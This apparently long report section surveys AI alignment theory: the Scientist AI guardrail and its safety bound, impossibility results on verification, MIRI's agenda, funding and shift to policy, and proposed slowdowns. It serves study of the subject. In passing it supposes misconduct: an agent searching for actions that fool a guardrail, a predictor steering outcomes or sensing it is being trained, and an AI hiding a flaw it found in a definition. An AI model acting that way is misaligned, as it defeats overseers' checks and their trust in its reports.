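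The Scientist AI proposal attributes unwanted goals to two features of present training. Models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for the effects of their answers, such as a user's approval. The Scientist AI would avoid imitation by separating facts from claims in its training data. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, and the AI would have to estimate separately whether this is true. It should learn to use facts about the world to explain what people say, because one fact can explain many statements.

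Bengio and colleagues hope that a question in factual form will then get the predictor's own estimate instead of an imitation of what a person would say. The two reporters in ARC's diamond vault example differ in the same way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design solves the problem only partly, because the network could still represent things that never appear in its verbal statements.

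The design requires training to be consequence-invariant in order to remove the second source of goals. The training process compares the predictor's answers with a fixed set of data, and never rewards or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor can still learn to predict those effects, which it must do to work as a guardrail. Before the surrounding software releases an answer or lets another AI system act, the predictor estimates how much this would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with doing nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the software withholds the answer or blocks the action.

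### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They group predictors into bands by training loss, and prove that at every stage of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

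R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's values are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

Assuming C exists, the proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on how large C and R are. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan requires the predictor to underestimate the danger of each of its 40 steps. If each underestimate had an independent probability of one half, the probability of all 40 would be about one in a trillion. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards causing harm.

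However, the mistakes may not be independent. A single false belief, for example that a certain kind of software is harmless, could make the predictor underestimate all 40 steps. Multiplying the halves would then mislead, as it did for the circuit whose 30 bits were all copies of one coin toss. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a hidden goal would have to produce a particular pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss. Nobody has measured either number for a real network.

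They also assume that, with the guardrail in place, a perfect predictor, one that drew exactly the right conclusions from the data, would be safe over a whole series of answers. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The design is incomplete. The paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method, and the plan is to train the predictor from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model. LawZero has also published a non-technical overview and a study in which language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters could detect and locate disturbances to their own internal activity. Since developers add some kinds of disturbance mainly during training, this ability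 could help a model tell whether it is being trained.

### How strict the threshold has to be

A guardrail that looks strict for one action can be much too loose for a system that takes millions. Suppose it allows any action whose probability of harm is at most one in 10,000. A system that takes a million actions at that limit will cause about 100 harms on average. With a limit of one in 100 million, the expected number is at most 0.01, so the chance of even one harm is at most 1%, whether or not the risks are independent.

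Bengio and colleagues measure each increase in the risk of harm in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.01, the total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A harm that started with a one-in-a-million chance would then have about a 2% chance. Bengio and colleagues therefore set one limit for each answer and another for the whole series.

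A strict limit requires very accurate predictions. An error of 0.001 is small for most forecasts, but it is 100,000 times a limit of one in 100 million. Checking such a limit directly would take hundreds of millions of comparable cases. Bengio and colleagues argue that confident mistakes should become rare on the questions that the predictor normally receives, but a determined agent might search for unusual ones. If the guardrail wrongly passes one in every 100,000 versions of a forbidden action, an agent that tries a million versions will find about ten that pass. The safety case leaves questions designed to fool the predictor for later work.

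The limit would also block many useful actions. If the predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance to a theory on which a new drug is deadly, the guardrail must block the first trial until more evidence makes that theory 100 times less likely. This caution protects people when the predictor is unsure, but the evidence may be hard to get without a trial. Users of the guardrail must therefore choose between safety and usefulness. LawZero says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that may be true only of the predictor.

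### Unnamed harms, feedback loops and wrong models

Both designs guard only against harms their specifications cover. If the rules for the DNA machine cover human disease but not crops, the verifier could approve a sequence that destroys the wheat harvest. The Scientist AI's designers could describe harm in ordinary language, and the predictor would consider several meanings of the description, so a phrase such as "serious damage to what people depend on" might cover the wheat. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that withstood optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself.

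They argue that an imperfect definition is good enough because it affects only the guardrail and gives the predictor no goal to pursue. This is reasonable for a predictor that only answers questions. But an agent working behind the guardrail has a goal, and its most effective plan may cause a harm that the definition leaves out, as happens with incomplete goals in general. Designers can reduce this danger by limiting what the system can do instead of listing bad results. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computer chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

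A predictor can steer events when its forecasts affect them. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend on the published forecast. If the forecast gives an upward step any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor with a hidden goal could therefore move the number towards 5 by choosing among equally accurate forecasts.

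A consequence-invariant predictor could not steer towards 5, because its forecasts would have to be mirror images around zero. If it favoured upward steps at −3, it would have to favour downward steps equally at 3, but steering towards 5 requires favouring upward steps at both. The condition would still let it steer towards zero. Bengio and colleagues also impose the condition only on the training process, because a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

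A harmless predictor can also become part of an agent. A simple program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, describe the result and query it again. The program would then pursue a goal even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues want any such program to follow explicit rules that people have audited, but their theorem does not show that the resulting agent is safe. LawZero says it is now researching such agents.

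Errors in the world model affect the two designs differently. A guaranteed safe system can compare its model with events and switch to a backup, as long as signs of an error appear before it causes a disaster. The Scientist AI considers many theories at once, so it can be cautious about a hazard that only a few of them predict. But its theorem defines danger by the best conclusions anyone could draw from the training data, not by what would happen. If the data contain no hint of a hazard, a predictor can count as safe under the theorem even though its answers will cause harm.

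### What no procedure can check

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out any guarantee of alignment. The best-known argument uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way, such as never causing harm, and others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

To see why, suppose somebody had a procedure for deciding whether any given program is harmful. To find out whether some harmless program ever stops, they could write a new program that runs it and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful if and only if the first one stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

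Building only systems that come with proofs avoids this result. The theorem rules out a procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but not a proof that a particular program is safe. A verifier that can return "not proved" never has to decide the hard cases, though it will reject some safe programs. Nobody knows whether proofs can be found for systems as capable as those companies want to build. Nayebi's result about modified agents has the same limit, since it concerns a test for arbitrary agents.

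*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several further results, including work by Agarwal (2026), Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) and Ball and colleagues (2026).

| Result | What it rules out | Does building only systems with proofs avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, on systems that can run any program | A procedure that decides an alignment property for all of them | Yes, by rejecting any system without a proof |
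| Agarwal, on simple neural networks | A method that is fast for every network, unless a widely held conjecture is false | Only for networks with proofs short enough to find and check |
| Agarwal, on testing | Certifying behaviour on unlimited inputs from a finite number of observations | Yes, because a proof can use the system's structure |
| Alfonseca and colleagues, on monitoring | A monitor that always decides correctly whether an action will cause harm | Yes, if it may block whatever it cannot judge |
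| Ball and colleagues, on filters | A fast filter that separates harmful from harmless prompts for every language model | Yes, if the proof covers every prompt, so that safety does not depend on a filter |

The result on simple networks matters most in practice, because real computers have finite memory and one could in principle check everything they might do. A network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible input combinations, far too many to try. Proofs can often avoid trying them all, but computer scientists generally believe that some networks are safe on every input yet have no short proof of safety. Developers would therefore have to design networks that are easy to verify.

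Nayebi (2025) studied how much information people and AI systems must exchange before they roughly agree about many goals. He proved that the minimum grows with the number of goals and participants, however rational the participants are and however fast they can compute. Agreement on everything that people value may still be possible, but it would require a lot of communication. This limit also applies to systems built with proofs, because people must settle the specification before anyone can prove that a system meets it. They can reduce the communication needed by agreeing on fewer goals, as they would for a DNA machine that only has to avoid making pathogens and poisons.

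Großmann concludes more broadly that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions. He accepts that people can achieve narrow goals in restricted settings. He describes the results about verification as worst cases, but thinks worst cases are the right test for a general guarantee. However, a developer only needs a proof about the system it plans to release, not a method that works for every possible system.

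His objection to guaranteed safe AI, which concerns the world model, is stronger. He imagines a company that uses AI to improve how a protein binds to its target in a new treatment. This looks harmless until a pathogen appears that relies on a similar bond. If the pathogen did not exist when the world model was built, the model could not have included it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on assumptions, but reply that every safety method has some and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

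Großmann also argues that AI systems that are safe individually can cause harm together. Suppose a verifier proves that each of 1,000 AI agents will send a public office at most ten applications a day. If the office can read only 500 a day, the agents could overwhelm it with 10,000. Großmann supports the argument with examples and does not prove that a safety guarantee is impossible. A proof about all the agents together could avoid the problem, but the verifier would need a world model that includes every agent and a limit on their total applications, and the companies running the agents would have to share it.

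## What the programmes have delivered and whether there is time for more

Soares and Fallenstein chose the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda by four criteria. Each problem had to be tractable, meaning people could start making progress immediately; uncrowded, meaning ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it anyway; focused, meaning useful for building aligned systems in particular; and unsafe to delegate to AI systems. These criteria are also a fair test of what the work has achieved since.

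### MIRI's marks for its own progress

For several years MIRI graded progress in its public research from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). These grades come from its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) and *2017 in Review* (2018).

| Topic | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about mathematics, and world-models for embedded agents | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting successors | 3 | 4 | 4 |
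| Tolerating designers' errors | 1 | 1 | No separate mark |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | No separate mark |

Each mark depends on the year's largest technical result, so a 5 doesn't mean a problem was nearly solved. MIRI regrouped its topics during 2017, so the last two have no marks of their own for that year.

MIRI gave its highest marks to work on how an agent should reason, which includes logical induction. It gave its lowest to value specification and error tolerance, which cover two of the three questions the agenda set out to answer. It had predicted modest progress (a 3) on error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016, and gave itself a 1 both times. On trusting successors in 2017, it had predicted a 1 and gave itself a 4.

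The first criterion may partly explain this pattern. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that designing reliable agents raised more questions that researchers could already work on than the other two challenges did. A group that picks problems because it can start on them now will do a lot of work on reliable agents, whether or not that work is the most needed.

The criterion of focus was hard to apply. In 2017 MIRI began some exploratory research and kept it private, partly because it didn't know how much the results would also help capability work. If the researchers can't tell, a funder or government trying to favour safety theory over capability work will find it even harder to judge.

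### What the funders' reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it organised a long review before deciding on a grant in 2016. It asked for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy.

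Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, divided the review of four of the results among themselves. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the same four. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy reviewed the fifth, an unpublished result on logical induction, because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer.

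Overall, the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on formal proof systems, whose reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Summarising the advisers' impression, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The advisers also doubted the agenda's relevance. Most did not think solving its problems would be crucial, and there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and the leading systems are all products of deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.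 It gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the verdict is weak evidence. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed by good work of this kind 90% of the time and by poor work 95% of the time, a bad review reduces the odds that the work is good by only about 5%. But if reviews are such weak evidence, it is also hard for outsiders to tell whether the work is good, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to asking experts.

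The next grant was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and gives two main reasons. An outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. By then, Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, so it was less worried that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

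The result that changed Open Philanthropy's mind was therefore the one that no outside academic had reviewed in 2016. This suggests that the first assessment depended a good deal on what MIRI had written up by then. Still, the new evidence was a single review, which mainly answered the doubt about technical quality. After weighing its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical about the value of the research. It was prepared to pay for a chance that the work would prove extremely valuable, given how different it was from everything else. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years and saw the basic arguments for and against much as before.

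### A second agenda and a third

In 2016 MIRI started a second agenda, aimed at machine learning. Taylor and colleagues listed eight topics, most of them about stating a goal or limiting the damage from a badly stated one. MIRI's marks were lowest in these areas. The topics included systems that limit their side effects, systems that help an overseer judge their work, and research on mild optimisation, which had produced the quantiliser.

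Another topic was how a system could detect that its training examples fit more than one rule. Taylor and colleagues retell a story about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken in sunshine and all those of American tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise brightness. A better system would keep track of every simple rule that fits its examples, including both "bright means Soviet" and a rule about the tanks themselves. It would then ask somebody to label a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and the answer would eliminate the wrong rule.

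Existing methods of this kind came with guarantees only under strong assumptions, either that the possible rules were very simple or that the cases in use resembled those in training. If the Soviet army heard about the detector and disguised its tanks, the guarantee would no longer hold. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, because a very capable system might do great damage with a single mistake.

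The agenda was a main focus for about a year. MIRI (2017) announced in July that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, had left. In its review of 2017, MIRI says the researchers on this agenda had moved to other projects on good terms. It still considered the problems highly important, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work.

By then MIRI had started a third line of research, which involved more programming and was mostly kept private. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares on the part that excited him most, an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual procedure of training a network by many small adjustments. He concluded that the project had "largely failed", but was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying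 theory. One reason for giving up was that the work was too slow for a field with a deadline.

### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 because it had less hope that a technical solution would arrive in time and more hope for government action (MIRI, 2024). Some of its staff had not expected GPT-4 to be as impressive as it was, or the public and policymakers to take warnings about extinction as seriously as they did. MIRI thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

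The expected deadline had also moved closer. In 2017 MIRI thought it fairly likely that nobody would have built artificial general intelligence by 2035. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that it would arrive in nine years, or about 2032.

These statements concern the time available more than whether theory can work. MIRI did not announce that the problems of 2014 were unimportant or insoluble, and it kept some researchers working on them. But a shortage of time does not fully explain how pessimistic Soares and Yudkowsky had become. Both thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment.

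Others at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart argued that in the longer term MIRI could contribute more through research than through public communication, and wanted more experimental work alongside the theory. A commenter on the announcement thought people might solve alignment within ten years, "perhaps much sooner". By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same assumptions. On this view, slow progress by a few like-minded people is weak evidence that a problem is hopeless. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

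The comparison with physics is only somewhat encouraging, because the confusions we remember are the ones somebody resolved. It is still a reason not to judge theory in general by MIRI's experience. ARC and others started from different assumptions, although they have not solved the problem either.

By late 2025 the change was nearly complete. MIRI (2025) describes one team for communications and another for governance, and says it still supports "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year.

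### How many people do this work

The theory of ideal agents is still a small field, with only about 20 papers in the 2025 shallow review. Arb Research, which produced the review, spent about two hours on each entry, so its figures are rough, but other fields have far more papers.

The review estimates that between 100 and 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering networks, and it lists 33 outputs from that work in a year. The standard approach to alignment has more than 500 people. Research on making reinforcement learning safer, some of which is theoretical, has between 20 and 70. Assistance games produced five outputs. Safety teams of all kinds make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large AI companies the review compares.

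Some problems have moved from theory to experiment. One is how to extract what a model knows but doesn't say, which ARC posed using the example of a diamond in a vault. Arb Research counts 20 to 40 people working on this problem, and most of the nine outputs it lists are about existing language models. This research can show whether a method works on current models, which ARC's counterexamples could not. It does not resolve ARC's original worry about a system whose tricks no human could understand.

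The largest recent effort to bring in more theorists is probably the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. It invited proposals from experimenters as well as from theorists in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and offered up to £1 million per project. By February 2026 the fund had reportedly grown to £27 million and supported 60 projects. The £27 million is several times MIRI's annual budget, but the fund covers much more than the problems in the 2014 agenda.

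A problem may have few researchers because most have looked at it and decided that it is unhelpful or too hard, although the lack of researchers was meant to show that it needed more attention. Open Philanthropy's advisers took roughly this view in 2016. Researchers also left MIRI's second agenda, which suggests that having few people working on a problem did not make it tractable.

### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

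The shortage of people would matter less if AI systems could do the research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run many copies of it using large amounts of computing power. The company gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Arb Research found no named successor.

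AI systems have continued to improve. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure covers AI research in general, so it doesn't show that Claude can lead a quarter of the work on alignment theory.

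The strongest evidence about theory comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, together with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested less well-defined work. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they show that a system can carry out every technical step of a project and still fail to satisfy the people who know the question's purpose.

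If an AI system proves in Lean that a certain agent has no incentive to interfere with its shutdown button, nobody needs to trust the system, because a small program can check the proof. But the program can't check whether the Lean definition of "no incentive to interfere" covers everything people care about. The mathematics of utility indifference was right, but Soares and colleagues thought of a case that its definition did not rule out, in which the agent leaves out an emergency stop.

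AI systems could help to find such cases. A counterexample is often easy for people to check once it is found, as the emergency stop was. However, if a system reports no counterexamples, either the definition is good or the search was not good enough. A system could also find a flaw and not report it, if having the definition accepted served its goals. Using several unrelated systems to search the same definition would reduce this risk, but they might miss the same flaws if they had learned from similar data.

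Human attention would also limit the work. If a model proposed 722 definitions of corrigibility and one expert needed a week to think through each, the expert would need almost 14 years. More experts would help, but they may be hard to find. MIRI explained in 2018 that it used to require an extremely close match in research taste when hiring for its work on agents. In a related assessment, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that a graduate student with a supervisor would have been substantially more productive than MIRI.

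The 2014 criterion therefore seems about half right. People can now delegate much of the proving to AI systems, although Soares and Fallenstein did not single it out as safe to delegate. Even ARC plans to automate as much of its highly theoretical work as it can. Deciding what the theorems should be about is harder to delegate. Christiano expects that AI systems' conceptual research may for a while be "slop", work that looks good in the short term but isn't, which would leave people with even more to check.

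### How much time a slowdown might give

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He still wants rapid progress, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two.

His first concrete step was much smaller. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a second essay in which Amodei announces an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström, a mathematician who wants development to stop, calls the offer inadequate. He supposes that once AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waiting periods would add at most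 84 days, and probably fewer, because older models could continue the research in the meantime.

Christiano's forecast is closer to Amodei's hope. He thinks even a very successful effort to gain time would probably add months or years rather than decades, and that a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He also expects that people would spend much of this time on emergencies, so he wants theorists to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

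Past work gives some idea of what theorists could do in a year or two. The 2014 agenda listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem, and logical induction followed in 2016. That result is about the best case, and it consisted of a definition and an algorithm too slow to use. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle to trusting a successor, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues still called their results on it mathematical sketches. ARC posed its problem about the diamond and the two reporters in 2021 and has not solved it.

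AI assistance could shorten these times, but the amount depends on which part of the work takes longest. Suppose a problem would take people twelve years, half of it spent on proofs and half on finding the right definitions. If AI systems made the proofs 100 times faster but didn't help with the definitions, the work would still take just over six years. If they also made the search for definitions three times faster, the work would take about two years, which is within the range that Amodei and Christiano discuss. The case for a short slowdown therefore relies heavily on AI systems helping to find definitions, which is the kind of delegation with the least evidence behind it.

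A short delay could still help show which programmes deserve more effort. ARC, for instance, might find out within a year if its approach will fail. A year would not be enough to align a superintelligent system using a new theory, but it could keep people from relying on a theory that doesn't work.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants much more time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the research. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he describes, so he thinks it would probably have to be international.

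The halt MIRI proposes has no fixed length. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes agreements to hold back frontier AI "for a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward. The halt would end only when people's understanding had changed drastically and they could keep the systems out of the wrong hands. Theorists would have as long as they needed, but somebody would have to judge whether they had finished, and MIRI admits that regulators may find it difficult to tell when it is safe to continue.

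Soares proposes using the time to enhance human intelligence, or to emulate human brains on computers, because he thinks the risks are lower and success would be easier to recognise. The smarter people would then work out alignment, so the halt would have to last until they existed and had done the research.
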